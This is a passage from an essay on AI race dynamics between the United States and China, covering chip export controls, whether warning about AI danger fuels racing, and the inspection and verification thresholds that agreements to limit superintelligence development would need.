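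Chips are the best evidence that hoarding by one side leads to hoarding by the other. The United States sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and in 2024 China created a fund of about $47 billion for its own chip industry. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because they were building their own supply. If they succeed, the two countries will depend on each other less, and Hanson counted on that dependence to keep the peace. But China had already set ambitious targets for making its own chips in 2015, so the restrictions sped up an existing policy.

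### Whether it helps to stay quiet

Hanson advised people to avoid saying things that would make others think they were planning a total tech war. The obvious reply is that silence does not help if the danger is real. A technology that is worth 1,000 to whoever hoards it is still worth that if nobody writes about it. Governments have intelligence agencies and can read the companies' published results, and Flyorov's letter to Stalin shows that they can learn something even when publication stops. If they discover the stakes by themselves, they may do so late, with less time to negotiate.

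Silence is a better policy if the payoff from hoarding is only 8, because talk of a race could then needlessly destroy cooperation. People who do not know which game they are in have to weigh the risk of causing a race by speaking up in the harmless case against the risk of losing the only chance to prevent one by staying quiet in the dangerous case.

How people describe the danger can also affect whether governments race. Telling governments that the winner will rule the world amounts to telling them that hoarding is worth 1,000. Warning them that the AI may kill the winner along with everyone else gives them a reason to stop, because it lowers the value of winning. Reagan and Gorbachev did something similar in 1985 when they declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Yudkowsky has given both warnings about AI, but Trump's remark that whoever wins SI wins repeats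 only the first.

Open discussion is also necessary for any agreement. Governments cannot inspect each other for something they have not admitted is dangerous, and voters are unlikely to support limits on a technology if nobody has told them why. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes this discussion harder.

### What agreements could do

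In a smooth landscape, countries mainly need to avoid scaring each other, and they do not need a treaty to prevent anyone from dominating. The measures that the United States and China discussed in 2026 suit this goal well. An incident channel can keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods can show that a rival's new model is less alarming than its publicity suggests.

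In a steep landscape, an agreement to share results could keep one country from pulling far ahead, but each country would want to know that the other was not holding anything back. Suppose a country gets 20 if it alone hoards, 10 if both share, and only 4 if it is caught hoarding, because the other then starts hoarding too. Cheating is then not worthwhile if inspectors have a better than 63% chance of catching it. They may get more than one chance, because the cheater's advantage takes time to grow.

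Inspections would have to be far better if there were a cliff. If undetected hoarding has a payoff of 1,000, inspectors would need a 99.4% chance of catching it in time. A harsher penalty would lower that figure, which is part of the appeal of threatening to sabotage a rival's project. Sharing discoveries would not solve the problem, because one more discovery could still let someone take over. The countries would have to agree not to go near the cliff, which would require knowing roughly where it was.

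They would also have to include anyone else who could build AGI. A survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, and several of the people running them dismissed concerns about safety. Most of these projects have far less computing power than the leading companies, so an agreement between the United States and China could still cover most of the danger for some time.

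Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy. That expectation is doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public. They can use the same data centers to serve customers and to train the next model, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for as well as where they were.

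Large clusters of chips are still the easiest thing to inspect, because they use a lot of electricity and few companies can make the chips. But most of the Claude models of 2026 each took less computing than 30,000 chips could do in about three months. If a dangerous system needed no more than that, a country could hide the work among the many chips it was allowed to have. Limits on chips would work better against a project that needed hundreds of thousands of them, but they would become less effective each year that researchers found ways to do the same training with fewer.

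Inspectors would also have to be careful about what they revealed. If they reported that a rival was within a month of the leader, both might be tempted to cut corners on safety, as in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model. Inspectors could avoid this by reporting only whether each country had stayed within the agreed limits.
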